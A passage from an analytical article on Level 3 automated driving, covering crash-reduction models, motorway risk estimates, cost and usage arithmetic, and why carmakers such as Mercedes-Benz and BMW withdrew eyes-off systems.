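| Outside the system's operating conditions | 11–12% | 5–7% |

The motorway figure implies that automated cars avoid a large share of their crashes. If every crash involved a single vehicle, 30% of crashes would involve an automated car, and these cars would have to avoid about 62% of those crashes to cut the total by 18.5%. If every crash involved two vehicles meeting at random, 51% of crashes would involve at least one automated car, and avoiding 36% of those would be enough. The required share probably lies between these two figures, which is ambitious but not absurd for a system that never gets tired or looks at a phone.

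These results also come from well-equipped cars, with aids such as precise positioning and radio links to other vehicles and the roadside. Hi-Drive's systems were not specifically Level 3. A Level 3 car without those aids might do worse, and a car that can drive itself only in traffic jams would do so for far less of the distance.

Hi-Drive took some of the dangers into account. Its researchers simulated crashes that might follow when an automated car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Lehtonen and Innamaa describe the additional accidents as minor. The team also reviewed research on slower changes, such as drivers losing their skills or travelling more. They judged these effects to be small to medium but left them out of the percentages. Simulation is weakest on the handover, because simulated drivers make only the mistakes that researchers program into them. Modellers can draw on the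 takeover experiments, but their results are then subject to the same limits as those experiments.

The last row of the table covers driving outside the automated system's operating conditions, when a person drives and the car's better sensors and computers only assist. Buyers of automated cars would get some protection on every trip, including trips when they never switch the automation on, but they could get the same protection from a car that had the sensors and no Level 3 feature.

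### A net benefit from cars that should not be called automated

Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, which studies vehicle safety for British insurers, and Iain Knight of the consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety reached a similar result eight years earlier. In *Defining & Regulating Automated Driving*, a paper for the 25th Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference in 2017, they predicted that cars with Level 2 and Level 3 systems would prevent far more crashes than they caused. They nevertheless proposed that only Levels 4 and 5 should count as automated, and that everything up to Level 3 should be called assisted driving.

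Avery and Knight's model starts with a forecast of casualties if carmakers introduced no new technology. They divide crashes by type, road, speed, weather and light, work out which ones each technology would prevent or make less severe, and adjust for how many cars have the technology and how often drivers use it. They checked the method against automatic emergency braking, the only technology with plenty of real-world evidence, and the forecast was near the low end of the measured effects.

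A second model estimates how many crashes would occur that would not have happened in manual driving, for instance because a driver failed to respond to a takeover request. It uses crash rates, failure rates of electronic parts, experiments on drivers, and published data on how often test cars signaled for help. Avery and Knight found that the number of new crashes was small and that about ten times as many were prevented. They considered the number of new crashes uncertain because few systems were on the road in 2017.

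But most of those crashes were prevented by what they call a "safety net", emergency braking and other systems that are always on and work on all kinds of road. Suppose the safety net prevents 100 crashes and the Level 2 or 3 system causes ten. The car as a whole prevents 90, which is an excellent result, but it would prevent 100 without the automated feature. To be justified on safety grounds, the feature has to prevent at least ten crashes that the safety net would not.

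Avery and Knight thought that it would prevent some. An ordinary emergency braking system has to wait until the last moment, because the driver may be about to change lanes and would find early braking annoying. A car that is already doing the driving can brake sooner. That should help with front-to-rear collisions, which made up 35% of crashes on British motorways. Avery and Knight put these at only 0.7% of all injury crashes in the country, however. (Their other figures suggest nearly 2%, since they say motorways had 5% of all casualties, but either number is small.)

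They proposed calling cars either assisted or automated because they worried that drivers would overestimate cars whose makers called them automated, and thought that two categories would be easier to understand than SAE International's six levels. A car would be called automated only if its driver could legally ignore the road completely. In an assisted car, the driver would remain responsible, at least as a backup, and the law would not relax the rules on phones or other distractions.

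So the forecast is consistent with the proposal, since it covers a whole car, safety net included, and the proposal is only about what drivers should believe about one of the car's features. The forecast also depends on the proposal, because Avery and Knight assumed that Level 3 drivers would have no more freedom than Level 2 drivers and that few people would therefore pay for the system. They say that if regulators allowed other activities, or if Level 4 proved too expensive, many more people would buy Level 3 and the number of new crashes would change substantially.

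Lawmakers in Germany and Britain have since chosen instead to free Level 3 drivers from the duty to watch the road, so Avery and Knight's net benefit is not a forecast for cars used under those laws. Supporters of Level 3 can answer that the cars are also better than those in the model. Regulation 157 requires cars to brake for hazards by themselves and to stop if nobody responds. Avery and Knight had asked for this, but they wanted every such stop to end at the side of the road because they feared "catastrophic claims" if a car stopped in a fast lane.

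Their two categories would also have a drawback. A driver who learns that Level 3 is merely assisted driving will supervise it, and will get the same comfort as the L3Pilot participants but none of the free time. The proposal solves the safety problem by having drivers keep watching the road, so those who value Level 3 because it lets them look away would lose that benefit.

### How much of the risk a motorway system can reach

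A system can prevent crashes only when drivers use it. It reduces a driver's total crash risk by *s* × *u* × *e*, where *s* is the share of that risk the system covers, *u* is the share of the covered risk for which the driver has it switched on, and *e* is the proportion by which it cuts risk while on. For example, if a feature covers 10% of a driver's risk and halves it, a driver who always uses it there reduces their total risk by 5%.

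For a driving system used on British motorways, 10% may be too high. Avery and Knight report that motorways carried 20% of the country's traffic but had only 5% of its road deaths. A system that halved motorway deaths would reduce all road deaths by 2.5% if every vehicle on the motorway used it all the time, and by 1.25% if drivers used it for half the distance.

Individual drivers who spend much of their time on motorways can gain more. Avery and Knight's figures imply that motorways had about a fifth as many deaths per kilometre as other British roads. The table is based on that ratio and on a system that halves the risk while it is on.

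| Share of distance on motorways | Share of risk on motorways | Fall in total risk, always on | Fall in total risk, on for half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 80% | 46% | 23% | 11% |

The numbers are rough, since they include deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car and are based on the assumption that the system is equally useful in all motorway conditions. A sales representative who spends most of the day on motorways might still reasonably buy Level 3 for safety, but the average driver would benefit more from good emergency braking on country roads. A feature that works only in traffic jams can prevent even fewer deaths, because low-speed crashes seldom kill anyone.

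The possible harm is limited for the same reason. If a badly designed system doubled the risk whenever it was on, an average British driver who always used it on motorways would face 5% more risk overall. Level 3 is therefore unlikely to change most people's chance of dying on the road by much either way, so comfort and time should matter more in their decision. Other road users don't get to choose, so even a small increase in their risk would be hard to defend.

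### What crash records would have to contain

L3Pilot, Hi-Drive and Avery and Knight all modelled crashes rather than counting those of customers' cars with a Level 3 system switched on. The road tests were far too short to measure a crash rate. L3Pilot's cars covered roughly 200,000 motorway kilometres under automation. Even if they had no crashes over that distance, the true rate could have been as high as one every 67,000 km, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone driving 15,000 km a year would then crash about every four and a half years. Safety drivers were also there to prevent crashes, so a lack of crashes would have been partly due to them.

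Suppose manual drivers have one injury crash per 10 million km on the roads where a Level 3 system works, and the system halves that rate. Researchers would need some 200 million km of automated driving to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. If 10,000 owners each used a traffic-jam feature for 110 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h, they would drive 33 million km a year and take about six years to reach that total.

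Comparing the crash rate of Level 3 features with that of all driving would make them look safer than they are, because they work only in suitable weather and on suitable roads. Early buyers also tend to have new, expensive cars with every available assistance system. The best comparison would be with the same model of car, driven by its owner on the same roads and in the same conditions.

Researchers would also have to decide which crashes to count. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires can help them identify crashes that happened under automation. But if a driver takes the wheel, misjudges the traffic and hits another car five seconds later, the system is already off. Counting only crashes with the system engaged would leave out the failed handovers that critics of Level 3 fear most, so researchers would also need to count crashes in the first half minute or so of manual driving after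 each takeover.

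## What the first Level 3 cars show about their value

Customers have driven Level 3 cars too little for crash records to show how safe the cars are, but the first models show how buyers responded. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all offered eyes-off driving, and by late 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW had removed it from their revised models. Critics conclude that drivers don't want Level 3, while supporters answer that the companies sold an expensive version that worked only at low speeds and in limited conditions.

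### What buyers could get

Honda became the first carmaker to offer a Level 3 car in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a system that drove in expressway jams at up to about 50 km/h. That July, Fortune (2021) called the Legend a rare exception in a market where even the most advanced features were Level 2. A hundred leased cars are too few to show much about demand.

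Mercedes-Benz started selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for the S-Class and the electric EQS. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* reports that the system worked only in daylight and decent weather, on divided highways the company had already mapped, with another vehicle ahead in the lane. Sensors in the wheel arches checked how wet the road was. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the company raised the system's speed limit in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. T3 found that the faster version still needed a vehicle to follow and a road that precisely matched the car's detailed map.

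American buyers got a system that worked only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada. InsideEVs lists its other conditions as daytime, good weather and readable lane markings. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA announced a software update that let drivers use it in more situations, including some construction zones.

BMW added Personal Pilot L3 to the 7 Series in March 2024.

| System | Roads | Top speed | Other conditions | Price |
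|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, Germany, 2022 | Mapped motorways | 60 km/h | Vehicle ahead, daylight, decent weather | €5,000–7,000 for three years |
| Drive Pilot, Germany, from late 2024 | Mapped motorways | 95 km/h | Vehicle ahead, exact match with the map | Similar range |
| Drive Pilot, United States | Parts of California and Nevada | 64 km/h | Daytime, good weather, readable markings | $2,500 a year |
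| Personal Pilot L3, Germany | Motorways with separated carriageways | 60 km/h | Good weather | €6,000 |

Drive Pilot costs about €1,700 to €2,300 a year in Europe, based on figures in Fortune (2024). Other reports put the option at up to €9,000.

The need for a vehicle ahead probably made the engineers' job easier. If a lorry has just driven along a lane, there is unlikely to be a stationary car or a lost load in it. Without the lorry, the sensors have to detect such obstacles at a distance, which gets harder as speed rises. So the restrictions that annoyed customers also kept the system out of situations that are hard to engineer for.

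### How much of a commute the systems covered

Each of these limits excludes some driving, and together they exclude most of it. Suppose a woman commutes for 45 minutes each way, 27 of them on a motorway where the system may operate. For nine of those minutes the traffic moves at less than 60 km/h, and for 16 minutes she is behind another vehicle at less than 95 km/h. Over the year, three-quarters of her commuting is in daylight and 85% is in good enough weather. Roadworks, worn markings, gaps in the map and the time needed to switch the system on remove a fifth of the remaining time.

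These figures are guesses for someone who lives near a large city. The last row shows a system that nobody has sold yet. It would work day and night at up to 130 km/h, without needing a vehicle ahead to follow.

| System | Motorway time within the speed limit | Average eyes-off time per trip | Share of the trip | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 km/h | 9 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 10% | 34 |
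| Up to 95 km/h | 16 minutes | 8.2 minutes | 18% | 60 |
| Up to 130 km/h, day and night | 27 minutes | 18.4 minutes | 41% | 135 |

The 60 km/h systems would therefore drive about a tenth of her commute on average, but on more than a third of her trips she gets no eyes-off time, because it is dark or wet. On the others she gets about seven minutes, or five if she needs two of them to put her things away and settle down to driving again. At the American price of $2,500 a year, each eyes-off hour costs her $74.

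People who commute in heavier traffic would benefit more. Someone who crawls along a motorway for 40 minutes of a one-hour trip could look away for about 20 minutes on average, or a third of the journey. Someone who drives to work on country roads would pay for a system they couldn't use on the way. The first systems therefore suited only the small group of people who drove in very heavy traffic and were also buying a luxury saloon.

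### Why the carmakers withdrew

Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, never sold its Level 3 system. It announced in February 2025 that its AutoDrive technology, which included an eyes-off feature, was ready. By August it had shelved the programme because of high costs, technological challenges and worries about demand, according to Reuters. The company says the technology is available but has not reached the market, 快科技 reports. Because drivers never had the chance to buy the system, this case shows only what managers expected drivers to want.

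BMW left Personal Pilot L3 out of the revised 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. In March 2026 its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global, but that BMW would pursue it if a workable business model appeared. In 2021 the company had backed away from a pledge to offer Level 3 in the electric iX, citing safety concerns.

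Mercedes-Benz told Reuters that low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic limits had reduced American demand. WardsAuto also cites the burden of certifying the system state by state, and Jacobs cites rising costs and supplier changes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The company at first said it was only pausing Level 3. It told WardsAuto that it was working on a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and that the main things its latest cars lacked were backup systems for steering, braking and power.

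By November 2026 that plan had changed. Technology chief Jörg Burzer now intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026). Mercedes-Benz appears to have given up on the fast version of Level 3 as well as the slow one. This weakens the case that low speeds alone explain the retreat, although a Level 4 car would also let its owner look away.

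Regulation accounts for some of the limits. According to S&P Global, Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany are among the few countries that have written the wider UN rules into national law, and a driver who crosses a border may lose the feature. Drive Pilot's original 60 km/h limit also came from the law. When it went on sale, German rules allowed no higher speed for a system that could not change lanes and pull over by itself, according to SlashGear. But the UN rules have allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023, and Germany has adopted them. BMW still launched its system with a 60 km/h limit in 2024, and Mercedes-Benz went no higher than 95 km/h. S&P Global links these lower limits to the manufacturers' liability while the system is driving.

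### What it costs to make

McKinsey's upper figure for developing a Level 3 motorway system is $1.5 billion, about double the cost of Level 2 for city streets. A company that charged $2,500 a year would need 200,000 customers for three years to earn that back, not counting the cost of sensors. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot on two expensive models. A traffic-jam system may have cost less than $1.5 billion to develop, but it also appeals to fewer people.

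Each car then needs its own equipment. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that Level 3 adds €3,579 to the cost of producing a car, compared with €1,628 for Level 2 and €6,301 for Level 4. These figures come from earlier studies and apply once a tenth of new cars have the technology. The paper also assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles.

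By the same rule, small production runs are expensive. At a sixteenth of the mass-market volume, which is four doublings short, the Level 3 equipment would cost about 2.4 times as much (1/0.8⁴), or roughly €8,700 a car. BMW charged €6,000. The rule is crude, and BMW's real costs may have been quite different, but the example shows how a carmaker can get stuck, because the price can't fall until more people buy the system and few will buy it at that price.

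### What Level 2+ offers for less

Both German companies were improving their supervised Level 2+ systems while they were withdrawing Level 3. BMW's motorway assistant steers at up to 130 km/h with the driver's hands off the wheel, and it changes lanes when the driver looks in the side mirror. On the iX3, it comes in a €1,450 package that also handles traffic lights in town, and heise expects a similar price for the 7 Series.

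The woman in the example could use the hands-free system for nearly all of her 27 minutes on the motorway. Over four years, she would pay about €2 for each hour of hands-free driving. Personal Pilot L3, even if it worked after dark, would have given her about 45 eyes-off hours a year, at €33 each. It would be the better buy only if she valued an hour of looking away about 18 times as highly as an hour of resting her hands.

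In November 2026, a reporter for the German news agency dpa tried the new Mercedes-Benz system on the A81 near Stuttgart. The car accelerated to 130 km/h and overtook repeatedly while the driver's hands lay in his lap, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). Drive Pilot could not have driven this way, because it was limited to 95 km/h and stayed in its lane behind another vehicle.

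Mercedes-Benz is also putting the new system in many more cars. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) lists the CLA, GLC, GLE, GLS and S-Class among the models eligible for early access in California in December 2026. The rest of the United States follows in spring 2027. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) reports that the city version starts in Stuttgart and Munich, and that customers in Germany can order it from the first half of 2027.

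Carmakers find Level 2+ systems easier to sell across borders than Level 3 systems, because regulators have fewer legal questions to settle when the driver remains responsible. S&P Global expects Level 2+ to become the mainstream form of automation between 2026 and 2030, and Level 3 to be a smaller niche that grows more slowly. The consultancy Capgemini, cited by 快科技, forecasts that the market for advanced driver assistance will grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s.

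Level 2+ is not a full substitute for Level 3, because the driver still has to watch the road for all 27 minutes. But many drivers use their phones with Level 2 switched on anyway, and few people will pay thousands of euros to do the same thing legally. Demand for Level 3 may therefore be weak partly because some drivers who want to look away already do so with Level 2, which is cheaper but more dangerous.

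### Driverless taxis and the "transition" to Level 4

A passenger in a driverless taxi can sleep, drink or sit in the back, and never has to take over. If such taxis were cheap and available everywhere, few people would pay extra for a car that lets them answer emails in a traffic jam. But driverless taxis mostly serve large cities, while Level 3 is for motorways. Christoph Stiller, an automated driving researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told dpa that Levels 3 and 4 are about equally demanding technically but have different uses. He said Level 3 comes from carmakers whose customers drive their own cars, while Level 4 comes from taxi services such as Waymo's.

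Cost also limits how far taxis can replace Level 3 cars for now. If each taxi ride cost $10 more than driving, someone who commutes 220 days a year would pay an extra $4,400 for 440 trips, well above the price of Drive Pilot. Taxis would appeal mainly to people who could use them instead of owning a car.

Driverless taxis compete more directly for engineers and money. Tesla has concentrated on full autonomy and has not offered an eyes-off Level 3 feature for private cars. Mercedes-Benz is testing a driverless S-Class in Abu Dhabi and exploring a taxi service with Uber. A company that has to choose may well prefer driverless taxis, because they could open a new business, while Level 3 adds an optional feature to cars it already sells.

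Duboz and colleagues asked seven specialists about this succession of levels in May and June 2023. Four worked for companies developing automation technology, and the others included one from a carmaker and one from a trade association. Two called Level 3 a transition technology and thought Level 4's arrival could reduce demand for it. Two suggested that Level 4 should cost about as much as Level 3, and a third agreed. Similar costs would strengthen the case for skipping Level 3.

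The interviews with the specialists lasted 25 to 40 minutes and covered timing and cost, but not whether drivers would find Level 3 useful. Even if Level 3 is a transitional technology, the transition can be long. In the study's baseline scenario, Level 4 reaches 1% of new cars in Europe only in 2035, and even in the fast scenario Level 3 does not disappear until 2045. Someone who bought a Level 3 car in 2028 could drive it for a decade, perhaps the car's whole life, before a Level 4 replacement became common.

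Most of the specialists were too optimistic about the near future. They broadly accepted a forecast that Level 3 would reach 1% of new European cars in 2025, and expected it to reach the mass market, or 10%, by 2028. One per cent would be more than 100,000 cars a year, but S&P Global describes the systems on sale as niche, low-volume demonstrations. The one dissenter, who did not expect 1% before 2030, now looks closer to the truth. Four of the seven said Level 2 would stay on the market longer than the forecast assumed, which has proved correct.

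### The companies still going ahead

General Motors has the most detailed plan. In October 2026 it confirmed that its eyes-off system would start on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV, and then spread to petrol SUVs, pickups and crossovers (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The company has mapped about 965,000 km of North American roads for the system. According to early reports, a person would still have to drive on exit ramps and in complicated city traffic. Test cars with backup steering, braking and electrical power have covered more than 8 million km of American roads in eight months.

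These plans would remove most of the limits that held Drive Pilot back, though perhaps not the legal ones. Walford cites a report that only a few states, including California and Nevada, currently allow people to drive with their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel. General Motors says permitted use will vary by state. It has not announced a price.

The company's product chief, Sterling Anderson, no longer accepts the Level 3 label. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," he said, arguing that there is a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that do not, and that General Motors would skip it. He described a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 requires continuous supervision, so the description fits both. Under J3016, the motorway feature is Level 4 if the car can always reach a safe stop when nobody takes over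 at the exit ramp. If General Motors' car can do that, good sales would prove less about the value of Level 3 than its supporters hope.

Ford plans an eyes-off system for its more affordable electric cars, also in 2028, and Honda says it will try Level 3 again. Ford's plan would be more informative about price, because every Level 3 buyer so far has had to buy an expensive car to get the system.

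China's government first cleared a car with Level 3 capability in December 2025. Volkswagen intends to sell Level 3 cars in China from the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. The first will be two electric models, the ID. Unyx 06 and 07, using software developed with Horizon Robotics. The timing matches China's mandatory standard, which takes effect that July. However, S&P Global says that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at Level 3 as well as Level 2+. If that rule stays, drivers in China could look away from the road but not type on a laptop, so buyers would get much less for their money.

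Announcements like these have a poor record. A review cited by Duboz and colleagues found that, as of September 2022, none of the earlier predictions about Levels 3 to 5 had come true. Stellantis shelved its system six months after declaring it ready. The new plans show that some companies still expect people to pay for eyes-off driving and are spending money to develop it, but drivers have not yet shown whether they will buy it.

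### Did drivers reject the idea or the product?

Poor sales alone are weak evidence about whether drivers would value Level 3, because they are likely either way. Suppose a system like Drive Pilot had a 90% chance of selling badly if drivers see no value in Level 3, and an 80% chance if they would value it on most motorways but not for a few minutes in a jam. Poor sales would then raise the odds of the first explanation over the second by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1. Learning more requires looking at what changed while the cars were on sale and who was buying them.

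The increase in top speed to 95 km/h in Germany comes closest to testing whether more eyes-off time raises demand. In the commuting example, it nearly doubles that time, but Mercedes-Benz removed the system from the revised S-Class about a year later for lack of interest. This counts somewhat against the supporters, who might have expected demand to rise. But the faster version still covered less than a fifth of the trip, and it came late in the model's life. Neither German company, in its explanation, said how many customers ordered the option or how often they used it.

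An S-Class or a 7 Series costs well over €100,000, so the €6,000 option adds about 5% or less. People who can afford the car can usually afford the option, and if they turned it down, they probably thought it wasn't much use. High cost therefore better explains why carmakers lost interest than why these customers did, though it could be the deciding factor for buyers of cheaper cars.

The companies' own explanations favour Level 3's supporters. Mercedes-Benz blamed limits on speed, conditions and geography, and dpa suggests that BMW found too little demand because its system worked only at low speeds. Neither company reported that customers disliked the handover or resented having to stay available. A carmaker that hopes to sell a better product later has a motive to blame the limits of the current one, but Mercedes-Benz has kept to the same explanation since giving up on Level 3 altogether.

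On balance, the record is stronger evidence against the narrow systems than against eyes-off driving, but it does not show that a wider system would sell. That depends on how much an eyes-off hour is worth to the driver. If the woman in the example values it at $20, the 60 km/h system is worth about $670 a year to her and the 130 km/h system about $2,700. If either cost $2,500 a year, she would refuse the first and just about accept the second.

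Twenty dollars may be too high. Hi-Drive estimated that an hour of automated travel feels 12 minutes shorter than an hour of driving. Even if she valued her free time at $50 an hour, those 12 minutes would be worth only $10, and the 130 km/h system would be worth about $1,350 a year. She would then turn down both systems at the price Mercedes-Benz charged.
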